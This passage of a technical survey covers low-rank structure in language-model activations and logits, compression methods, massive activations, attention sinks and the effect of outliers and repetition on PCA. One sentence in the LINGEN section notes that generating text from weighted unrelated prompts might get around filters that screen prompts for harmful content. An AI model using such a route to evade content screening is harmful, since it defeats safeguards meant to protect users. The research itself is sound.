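There is good reason to expect activations to have lower rank than weights, because even a full-rank weight matrix W gives low-rank outputs when its inputs are low-rank. Compression methods exploit this by choosing the directions that best preserve a layer's outputs on sample text (calibration data), rather than those that best preserve W.

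Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *LRCC*, give the solution in closed form. If V_r contains the r leading right singular vectors of the layer's outputs, the best replacement for the weight matrix W is W V_r V_rᵀ, in their row-vector notation. Storing it as two factors takes r(d_in + d_out) numbers, where d_in and d_out are the input and output widths. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this saves space only if r is below 2,048, half the dimensions. An attention output that needs 39.1% of its directions is below that limit, and factoring saves about 22% of the projection's parameters. For an output that needs 95% of its directions, the factors would take nearly twice the space of the original matrix.

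Static low-rank methods, which use the same rank for every token, do badly in tests by Fontanari and colleagues. With the best of these methods, removing 10% of Llama-2-7B's parameters cut its average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks from 66.6% to 55.1%, and removing 30% cut it to 45.4%. These methods already choose directions by their effect on the layer's outputs, so the loss of accuracy is evidence against the claim that a few directions are enough for general behaviour.

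The damage is much larger than one might expect from the loss-recovery results for attention outputs, partly because Fontanari and colleagues compress all seven linear layers in a block, including those in the MLP. Errors at one layer also change the inputs of the next. Wang and colleagues truncate activations at only one place, so one can't tell from their percentages how far activations could be truncated everywhere at once.

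### Why studies arrive at different ranks

Retraining can recover much of the performance lost when a model's weights are made low-rank. Sy and colleagues build low-rank layers from an SVD of the weights, then train them to reproduce the original layers' activations. Simply discarding the weak directions in Mistral-7B's weights left it with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 12,365. About 2 million tokens of training reduced this to 13.1. After 13 million tokens, a model with a fifth fewer parameters than the original averaged 55.5% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with the original's 59.6%. This shows that a smaller model can learn to do much of the original's work, which is a weaker result than finding that the original used only a few directions.

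The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of attention outputs rises from 2,351 at layer 7 to 2,654 at layer 23. Removing 20% of Phi-3's parameters lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 63.6% when Sy and colleagues started with the lowest layers, and to 60.8% when they started with the highest. For Mistral-7B, the order made almost no difference.

Calibration data determines which directions count as strong. Fontanari and colleagues used 256 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At a 10% reduction, the static method Swift-SVD lost 6 points on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 24 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They suspect that truncation removes subspaces that particular tasks need. Sy and colleagues got better results from calibrating on instruction data than on a general web corpus.

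The answer can also depend on how much error is acceptable. In *D-com*, Tahmasebi, Pelluer and Kwon (2025) tested one low-rank version of Llama-2-7B that lost only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 19%. A multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the right option scores highest, but any change in the probability of the actual next token affects perplexity.

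The order in which we count directions also affects how many seem necessary. Wang and colleagues added directions in order of variance. Their 96.9% for the residual stream therefore shows that some low-variance directions matter, but it does not rule out a smaller set of well-chosen ones. Chowdhury, Asante and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, change the order by taking account of gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. They replace the covariance matrix of the activations with

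C = Cov(y) ⊙ aaᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and a has one weight per coordinate. With full gradient weighting, aᵢ² is proportional to the average squared gradient at coordinate i. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to keep.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1, and the average squared gradient is 20 times as large at the second. PCA with one component would keep the first. Weighting the variances by the average squared gradients changes their ratio to 9 to 20, so PCA would then keep the second.

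In a test of Llama 2-7B on school mathematics, Chowdhury and colleagues matched the accuracy of the best unweighted method with models up to 55.4% smaller. Part of the apparent rank of activations therefore comes from variance that has little effect on the task. The method weights each coordinate separately, so it could still miss an important direction spread over many coordinates.

### A few directions on narrow inputs

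Results for specialised models look very different from those for general ones. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics, compressed it, and then fine-tuned it again. Their 8-bit version shrank by 82%, from 6.74 to 1.19 gigabytes, while accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 66.0% to 56.8%.

| Study and model | Parameters removed | Training | Test | Accuracy before and after |
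|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontanari and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 10% | None | Seven reasoning tasks | 66.6% to 55.1% |
| Sy and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 20% | Distillation on 13 million tokens | Nine general tasks | 59.6% to 55.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, Llama 2-7B | 82% | Fine-tuning on mathematics, before and after | GSM8K | 66.0% to 56.8% |

The studies also differ in training and weighting, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of narrow inputs. Wang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by using the same model without retraining it. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream has an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text from many domains and 2,000 on GitHub code. The effective rank of attention outputs hardly changes, at 2,356 on the Chinese text and 2,410 on the code.

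Tahmasebi and colleagues studied the narrowest case, a single prompt, by decomposing each prompt's activations separately in Llama-2-7B. They first removed the coordinates with many extreme values, about 3% of the total, and decomposed those on their own. This is close to a direct test of the low-rank-plus-sparse model, with outlier columns as the sparse part.

| Layers decomposed | Rank | Accuracy on science questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
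|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.8% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 69.0% | 17.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 72.7% | 13.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 70.2% | 17.0 |
| All | 1 | 26.6% | 168,218 |

Restricting activations to twenty directions per prompt preserves most of the model's accuracy when applied to only a few layers, and even one direction works surprisingly well in four layers. Restricting every layer to one direction reduces accuracy to chance. Removing outlier coordinates helps considerably up to about 3%, but removing more than 5% adds very little.

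An activation matrix with 40 tokens has rank at most 40, so for a short question, 20 directions can be a large share of the maximum. Different prompts can also use different directions, so low rank within each prompt is compatible with high rank over a large body of text.

Fontanari and colleagues use these differences between tokens in their method, LRCC, which keeps several nested sets of directions and trains a small router in each block to choose one set for every token. LRCC reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for the static version with 10% removed, at the same average number of active parameters. This fits the idea that some tokens need more directions than others. But LRCC trains its routers on the model's loss, while the static versions receive no training, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

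### Low rank in a model's outputs

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) looks for low rank in a model's predictions instead of in a chosen layer. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

They build a matrix with one row per prompt and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the joined prompt and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For the prompt "The airport opened in", the continuation "1974 with a" and the token "runway", the entry is the mean-subtracted logit of "runway" after "The airport opened in 1974 with a". In practice, prompts and continuations come from different texts, so most of the joined texts make little sense.

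The largest matrices use about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations. To keep the matrices manageable, Golowich and colleagues include only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation, which still gives about half a million columns. The models include OLMo, Llama and Gemma, as well as Mamba, which is not a transformer.

### Why the hidden size does not explain it

A model computes its next-token logits by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix, so a table of next-token logits alone automatically has rank at most the hidden size, which is the number of coordinates in that activation. This limit no longer applies when the table includes continuations.

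The full matrix can have high rank even when the hidden size is one. In that case, the logits after any text are a multiple of one fixed vector. If three prompts and three continuations are each numbered 1 to 3, and the multiple is 1 when the numbers match and 0 otherwise, the three rows of the matrix are independent and its rank is three. With 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, the rank could be as high as 10,000. A low rank across continuations is therefore evidence about how the model uses its prompt.

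Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values fell roughly as a power law:

σᵢ ≈ C · i^(−α)

The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 in most other cases. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374, so the architecture alone does not produce the structure, which appears early in training.

If the exponent is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of directions can reach any chosen accuracy, whereas below 0.5 the number needed grows in proportion to the matrix. The exponent of 0.536 is meaningful because it is above this threshold, though only slightly.

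For a matrix with 10,000 singular values that follow this law exactly, the first 500 account for about 76% of the sum of squares. If the matrix grew without limit, their share would drop to about 39%, and reaching 90% would take more than ten trillion directions. Golowich and colleagues leave the largest singular value out of their fit, so these shares leave it out too. They also report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as they add prompts and continuations. The outputs are far more concentrated in their leading directions than a random matrix would be, but the measured decay does not support the claim that a low-rank approximation would be highly accurate.

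A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured the error directly, using 4,000 prompts and continuations generated by OLMo2-1b. The average error per logit fell approximately as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would require a rank about 1,000 times as high. The paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model with approximately low logit rank by querying its logits, but acknowledges that the proof requires the error to fall much faster than this.

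### Generating a reply from unrelated prompts

Low rank means that the rows of the logit matrix are related, so one prompt's row is approximately a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text from OLMo-1b without showing it the target prompt during generation. Their procedure, LINGEN, works as follows:

1. Fit weights so that the weighted sum of 40,000 other prompts' rows matches the target prompt's row on a set of 10,000 continuations.
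2. Give the model each of the other prompts, followed by whatever text the procedure has generated so far, and record the next-token logits.
3. Add up these logits with the fitted weights, convert the result to probabilities and sample the next token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next token.

The test used 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five replies of 15 tokens each. LINGEN's predictions were closer to the full model's than were those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model limited to the last five tokens. LINGEN also did better than a version with weights fitted only on next-token logits, which predicted the first token well but later tokens poorly. This is further evidence that the relations between prompts extend beyond the low rank that the hidden size forces.

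In a harder test, Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the 40,000 prompts, and likewise among the continuations, making both nonsense. LINGEN became less accurate but still beat all the baselines. One generated continuation of a sentence about a radio station in Oklahoma included the phrase "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". They point out that such a method might get around filters that screen prompts for harmful content.

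The method still needs the target prompt, because fitting the weights in step 1 requires the model's logits on that prompt. They expect that another model could supply the weights, since different models have similar relations between prompts, but they have not tested this. Because the experiment uses 40,000 weights, it tests whether linear relations carry over to new text, not whether the number of directions is small.

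### An equivalent latent-variable model

If the logit matrix has rank exactly d, d numbers are enough to summarise any prompt for the purpose of predicting what follows. Golowich and colleagues prove that the model is then equivalent to a simple recurrent one, a time-varying input-switched affine network (ISAN). It keeps a hidden state x of d numbers and generates text with two rules:

- sample the next token zₜ from softmax(Bₜxₜ₋₁)
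- update the state to xₜ = A xₜ₋₁, where the matrix A depends on t and on the token zₜ

The network's only nonlinear step is the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. Conversely, every such network with a hidden state of d numbers has a logit matrix of rank at most d at each split between prompt and continuation.

The update can be linear because a prompt's row already contains the logits needed after a token is added to the prompt. For example, the logits for "The airport opened in" are the entries in the row for "The airport opened" whose continuation begins with "in". If one prompt's row is a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, the same weights give its new row after the same token is added to every prompt.

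The equivalence requires exact low rank, but real models have only the slow decay described above. The state x also doesn't correspond to the activation at any particular layer. A transformer keeps activations for all earlier tokens and can attend to them again, so its information about a prompt is spread over many vectors. Low logit rank would mean that these vectors jointly contain d useful numbers for predicting the continuation, but the activation matrix at any one layer could still have full rank.

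## Where do the outliers come from, and are they really sparse?

Wang and colleagues removed the activation vectors with the largest norms before they measured rank. Delisle and Tan kept them and found that a single direction holds 97% of the residual stream's variance in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these vectors contain massive activations, so their origin matters for any claim about rank.

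### Size, position and coordinates

Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that small models show the same pattern at lower values, so these cut-offs do not suit every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model, the first token has values above 1,000 at coordinates 1423 and 1806.

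Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations. The same items rarely did so at later positions, and the main exceptions were delimiters such as full stops and newlines.

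The coordinates are fixed once a model is trained, but they differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates. In the copy they followed through training, the three coordinates that were largest at the end first became the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

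### How early layers write them

Massive activations appear suddenly. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP of layer 7 writes them, and the MLPs of the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The layers in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less at these coordinates, so the massive activations persist through most of the network.

Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism in Llama 2 7B. Its MLPs take a normalised activation h and compute

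MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where the three W's are weight matrices and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU returns its input almost unchanged. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of h, or in other words a quadratic function of h. At the massive coordinates, one term dominates this function:

output at coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

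The direction s is nearly the same for all massive coordinates, and only the gain λₖ differs. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 100 and 50. A token with s · h = 0.1 produces values of 1 and 0.5 in those coordinates, while a token with s · h = 10 produces 10,000 and 5,000. This explains why the same few coordinates become massive together, in nearly fixed proportions, and only on tokens that point along s.

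The first token's representation points along s because the token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to that representation in every prompt, and the map turns it towards s. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has much the same effect.

The number of layers that produce massive activations varies between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP favours the first token and the MLP then amplifies it. Sun and colleagues report that two layers produce them in Qwen2.5-7B. Large activations can also arise without MLPs. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, a model with attention layers in place of MLPs still reached values of 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

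### From massive activations to attention sinks

An attention head scores each token up to and including the current one by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. In many heads, the first token receives most of the weight regardless of the text. A token like this is called an attention sink.

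Normalisation connects the two phenomena. Before each module, a step called RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. If two tokens have activations (3000, 1500, 2, −1) and (3000, 1500, −4, 3), both activations have the direction (0.89, 0.45, 0.00, 0.00) to two decimal places, so they are almost identical after RMSNorm. The tokens' keys are then nearly identical too, in every prompt, and an attention head can learn queries that always match them.

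Sun and colleagues trained variants of their 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each to test whether either phenomenon can occur without the other. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads with an attention sink.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each module | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
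| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output multiplied by a gate computed from the activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The DynamicTanh model has sinks without massive activations, and the last row shows very large activations with few sinks. The standard design links the two, but neither is necessary for low perplexity.

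### What purpose do they serve?

Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed that massive activations act as an implicit bias, a constant the model can use regardless of the input. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), they found that setting just the few largest values to zero makes a model collapse, and that small GPT-2 models with explicit learned biases for keys and values do not develop massive activations.

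An experiment by Delisle and Tan supports this account. They replaced each token's score on PC1 with the average score over all tokens, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average score *at the same position* left the loss at 2.60. The model therefore needs the score, but the score carries almost no information about the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position average. That would make sense if its massive activations occur at positions that vary from text to text.

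GPT-OSS should be a good test of the bias account, because each of its heads has a built-in learned sink. Qiu and colleagues find no massive activations in it, as the account predicts, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that they persist on the first token. Qiu and colleagues average over layers, while the other paper looks at each layer separately. This difference does not obviously explain the conflict, because averaging did not hide the massive activations in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

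Qiu and colleagues favour a different account, in which outliers control the size of the other coordinates. RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it turns (1, 1, 1, 20) into about (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2), so the large coordinate causes the other three to shrink tenfold. The learned weights applied after normalisation can then suppress the outlier itself. Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.006 at outlier coordinates, compared with an average of about 1.

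Their ablations used models with 2 billion parameters. Clipping the residual stream at 100 made training diverge, and clipping it at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Adding a learned gate after normalisation, so that the model could rescale activations directly, cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. Replacing normalisation with DynamicTanh removed most outliers but raised the loss to 2.216. Sun and colleagues saw no such harm from DynamicTanh in their larger model, so it is unclear how much models in general depend on outliers for rescaling.

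Barbero and colleagues (2025) offer a third account, in which sinks limit how much attention mixes tokens. Attention averages information across tokens, and too much averaging over many layers would make all tokens alike. A sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing. Consistent with this, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that attention spreads over many tokens in the first layers and narrows abruptly once massive activations appear, but this is only a correlation. The gated model in the table is better evidence, since it lost its sinks once it had another way to switch heads off. A fixed gate, which cannot respond to the input, left the sink ratio at 42%. But switching a head off also rescales its output, so this result fits both the mixing and the rescaling accounts.

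McClendon and colleagues examine a possible role for large activations in training. Gradients accumulate at the sink because many tokens attend to it. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the activation, so a large activation damps it. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient rose as the activation shrank, in nearly exact proportion. This confirms the damping but does not show that it is why the activations grow.

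Vemula tested whether massive activations are just a side effect of using one residual stream for both intermediate work and the final answer. He gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for the answer. An outlier formed there anyway, smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token. He concludes that the outliers serve a function. However, his comparison model with normalised queries and keys lost its concentration on the first token at about the same perplexity. Massive activations seem to be a solution that training readily finds but that other mechanisms can replace.

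### Why one long token collapses the spectrum

The entropy of the singular values falls sharply in the middle layers of many language models and recovers near the end. Researchers call this dip a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that a single token representation with a large enough norm produces the same effect, so the dip alone does not show that the model compresses its representations in general into a few directions.

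Let X be the uncentred activation matrix for one prompt, with rows x₀, x₁ and so on. M is the squared length of the first token x₀, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The theorem states that the largest singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. The proof takes one step. σ₁² is the largest value that ‖Xv‖² can take for any vector v of length 1, so every choice of v gives a lower bound. Choosing the direction of the first token, v = x₀/‖x₀‖, makes that token contribute M, and each other token contribute its squared length times cos² of its angle to x₀. Those contributions add up to αR.

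Since the squared singular values sum to M + R, the first direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the first of length 1,000 and the rest of length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so the first direction holds at least 99% of the total even if α is zero. If all 100 tokens are orthogonal, the effective rank from squared singular values is 1.1. Dropping the first token raises it to 99 without changing the other tokens, so a low entropy is not evidence that the model has compressed them.

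The paper tests the theory on six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. Changes in the first token's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy. The correlation between length and sinks was weaker, at 0.58. The pattern also appears in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-OSS 120B, but the paper tested each of these on a single prompt.

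Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. In Llama 3 8B, deleting the first layer's MLP output only at the first token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5, instead of the usual 0.02, and reduced the share of heads with a sink from at least 85% to zero. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B produce their massive activations in several stages, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage. In some models, sinks remained after the valley disappeared.

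The paper interprets the valley as a real stage of computation, in which the middle layers compress information before later layers refine it. As support, it shows that simple classifiers work best on activations from the middle layers. But this result is about what information the activations contain, and the theorem explains the valley without any compression of that information.

### How much of the first component is a few tokens?

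Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of their ten models. Training creates this dominance. In trained Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3 (counting from zero), but in an untrained copy it never holds more than about 5% at any layer.

Delisle and Tan also recomputed PC1 without the first position of each text.

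| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the start token that the tokenizer puts before every text. Without that token, excluding the first position barely helps, presumably because massive activations then occur at later positions too. The same explanation would fit Qwen-2.5-7B. Results for a related model, Qwen3-8B, support it, since excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations cut PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Excluding the first position therefore doesn't reliably remove massive activations, and filtering by activation length works better.

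PC1's share of the variance also depends on passage length, since first tokens make up a larger fraction of shorter passages. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049.

### Outliers that every token shares

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, argue that many outliers are not sparse events at all. They split the activation matrix of a Qwen3-0.6B model into its average row, repeated for every token, and a remainder:

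X = 1μᵀ + remainder

Here μ is the average activation and 1 is a column of ones, so the first term has rank one. In a deep layer late in training, the average accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical entry among the largest 0.1%. Early in training, the remainder dominated these entries.

Extreme values are much more common when tokens share an average that is far from zero. A normally distributed coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 goes beyond ±5 about once in 1.7 million tokens. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is still 1, it does so about once in six tokens.

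Cao and colleagues also show that μ and the leading singular direction have a cosine of about 0.99. Either a shared offset or massive activations could explain this alignment, because a few tokens with enormous activations also pull the average towards themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, where Delisle and Tan attribute PC1's dominance to massive activations, the cosine between the average and PC1 is 0.95. Better evidence of a shared offset is that nearly every token in the Qwen3-0.6B sample points partly along μ.

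Centring distinguishes a value shared by all tokens from large values in a few tokens. If a share q of tokens has the value a at some coordinate and the rest have zero, subtracting the average removes a fraction q of that coordinate's sum of squares. It removes everything if all tokens have the value, but only 0.8% if 0.8% of them do. Wang found that centring hardly changed the effective rank at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, so a few tokens must be responsible. Cao and colleagues study the inputs to matrix multiplications, which normalisation has usually rescaled. Rescaling shrinks the few enormous tokens, so the shared average stands out.

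Qiu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the residual stream itself, where a few coordinates, which they call residual sinks, have large values on most tokens. These are the outlier columns of the activation matrix, and they are sparse by coordinate but not by token. Removing a model's massive activations does not necessarily remove its residual sinks. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has no prominent massive activations and its largest value is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 still stands out on all tokens.

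### One dominant direction and nearly full rank

In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 holds 97% of the variance, yet Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 3,610 out of 4,096, or 88%. One reason both can be true is that this effective rank is computed from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Suppose one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. Each of the others then has a singular value about 1/360 as large as the first, but together they account for 92% of the sum of singular values. The effective rank is about 2,760, or 67%. If it were computed from variances, it would be 1.5.

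But the measure alone cannot explain an effective rank of 88%, because the highest possible when PC1 holds 97% of the variance is 67%. To reach 88%, or 3,610, PC1 must hold less than about 82%. The rest of the difference comes from Wang and colleagues' filter, which removes activations with large norms. In Llama-3.1-8B, it would remove the start tokens, and without them PC1 holds only about 3% of the variance.

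The lower ranks in the Qwen3 models are harder to explain. If the massive tokens in a sample all have about the same length and the others are much shorter, a filter at five standard deviations misses the massive ones only if they make up more than 3.8% of the sample. In Qwen3-8B, long tokens make up only 0.8%. The filter could still miss some if their lengths varied widely, but otherwise the residual stream of these models really is closer to low-rank.

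### Sparse and low-rank at once

Suppose 248 tokens in a sample of 31,000 (0.8%) have the same large value at the same two of 1,024 coordinates. This pattern affects 496 of about 32 million entries, so it is extremely sparse. It also has rank one, because it is a single direction multiplied by one score per token. Real massive activations come close to this pattern, since their values are nearly constant and in nearly fixed proportions.

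The recovery theorems do not allow such a pattern in either L or S. It violates the incoherence assumption on L because its direction lies on only two coordinates, and it violates the assumptions that S has random positions and balanced signs. The theorems that allow fixed positions do not cover it either, because at rank 50 they allow fewer than 50 such tokens.

Principal component pursuit would put the pattern in S because its penalty there is 2.8a, compared with about 22a in the low-rank part. The penalty is lower in S only because of how λ weights the two parts.

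Separating massive activations by length is simpler and needs no such theorem. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan got the same result whether they excluded tokens with activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median, so these tokens form a clearly separate group. The gap is smaller at layer 30, where cut-offs of 5 and 10 reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, but a cut-off of 20 removed almost nothing.

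Removing these tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's raw residual stream leaves an effective rank that is 88% of the maximum, so the outliers account for most of the stream's apparent low-rank structure.

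## How do clusters and repetition change the decomposition?

Massive activations are nearly the same vector each time they occur, so they form a small cluster very far from the other activations. Most clusters are less extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to them. It also explains how activations can need thousands of directions overall even though each one lies close to a subspace with only ten dimensions.

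### How many directions clusters need

If every activation sits exactly at one of K centres, each row of the activation matrix is a copy of one of K vectors, so the matrix has rank at most K, however many tokens it covers. Subtracting the average row lowers this limit to K − 1. The shifted centres, weighted by their shares of the tokens, add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others. Activations at two centres therefore lie on a line, and those at three centres lie in a plane.

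Real activations also vary around their centres, and their covariance splits exactly into two terms:

total covariance = Σₖ pₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ + Σₖ pₖCₖ

Here pₖ is the share of tokens in cluster k, mₖ is its centre, Cₖ is the covariance inside it, and m is the overall mean. The first term has rank at most K − 1, but the second can have a higher rank. If each cluster varies along r directions of its own, the whole matrix can have rank K − 1 + Kr, up to the number of coordinates. With 1,000 clusters and ten directions each, this formula gives 10,999, more than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B. The matrix can then have full rank even though a cluster label and ten numbers describe each activation exactly.

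### How much variance a repeated vector takes

Now suppose that a fraction p of the rows are copies of one vector, at distance R from the mean of the other rows. The copies pull the overall mean towards themselves by pR. They then lie (1 − p)R from the overall mean, and the other rows lie pR from it on average, on the opposite side. Along the line between the two groups, the copies add a variance of

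p(1 − p)²R² + (1 − p)p²R² = p(1 − p)R²

For example, if the other rows have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, a typical one is about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from their mean. If 1% of rows share a vector at distance 1,000 from that mean, they add a variance of 9,900 along one direction, while the other 99% contribute 4,055 across all directions. PC1 therefore accounts for about 71% of the total variance.

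| Share of tokens with the repeated vector | Share of variance in PC1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 31,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 10% | 96% |

Even a single copy of the repeated vector among 31,000 tokens is enough to determine PC1 here, because it adds a variance of 32 along a direction that otherwise has a variance of 1. The effective rank is still about 3,760 out of 4,096 when 1% of tokens are at the repeated vector.

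### When a repeated outlier moves into the low-rank part

A single strange row belongs in the sparse part, S, but if the same row occurs 10,000 times, it belongs in the low-rank part, L, which holds patterns that many tokens share. The number of copies at which robust methods move the row from S to L depends on their weight λ.

Outlier pursuit, the method for whole corrupted tokens, moves a repeated vector from S to L once there are enough copies. Suppose a matrix contains k copies of a vector of length R and is otherwise zero. Putting the copies in S gives a penalty of λkR. Putting them in L gives a penalty of R√k, the singular value of the rank-one matrix they form. The penalty is smaller in S only while k is below 1/λ². With the λ from the recovery theorem, that threshold is about 5.4 times the number of outliers the user allows for. If the user allows for 46 outliers among 31,000 tokens,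 which was the limit at rank 50, a vector moves into L after about 250 copies.

Principal component pursuit penalizes individual entries of S rather than whole rows. If k tokens share a vector with equal values on c coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the objective is lower with the copies in S as long as kc is below the number of tokens. With 31,000 tokens and 1,024 coordinates, a vector spread over all the coordinates moves into L after 30 copies. A vector that occupies only two coordinates, like the massive activations in the earlier example, stays in S until it fills half the sample. These thresholds don't account for the rest of the matrix, and a vector that already lies partly in the shared subspace moves into L after fewer copies.

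Whether a pattern ends up in L or S matters for anomaly detection, because an anomaly that recurs often enough in the reference data becomes part of the subspace that defines normal inputs.

### Duplicated text and frequent tokens

Repetition can also distort PCA even when no values are extreme. A language model computes each token's activation only from that token and the text before it, so a passage that opens many documents produces the same rows each time. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a 100-token licence notice at the start of 10,000 documents makes up 10% of the rows.

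Suppose again that the activations have unit variance in 4,096 coordinates and that the notice's 100 vectors lie at a typical distance from the mean, about 64. Each vector fills 0.1% of the rows, so it adds a variance of about 4.1 along its direction. The 100 directions are nearly perpendicular, so each has a total variance of roughly 5, compared with 0.9 everywhere else. The first 100 principal components would then describe one licence notice. Real spectra are not flat, so other directions may have more variance and a duplicated passage may not take up the first components, but repetition still biases the decomposition toward it.

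Frequent tokens have a similar effect. If commas are 5% of the text and their mean activation is 30 units from the mean of the rest, they add a variance of about 43 along one direction. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and lies equally far away adds 0.09. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it puts the comma's direction far above the word's, although the model may distinguish both tokens equally well. Removing duplicates, or giving every distinct token the same total weight, reduces this bias. But the result describes a different population, so the natural frequencies are better for compressing a model that will run on ordinary text.

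### Why attention draws tokens together

Averaging in attention makes tokens more alike. If two tokens have the values 1 and 3 and each attends equally to both, replacing their values with the average would make both 2 after one layer. Researchers use the term rank collapse for this loss of all differences between tokens. A transformer instead adds the average to the old values (a skip connection), so the tokens become 3 and 5 after one layer and 7 and 9 after two. The gap stays at 2 while the values grow, so the tokens become more alike relative to their size.

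Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, turned this into a theory by treating tokens as particles and depth as time. Token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

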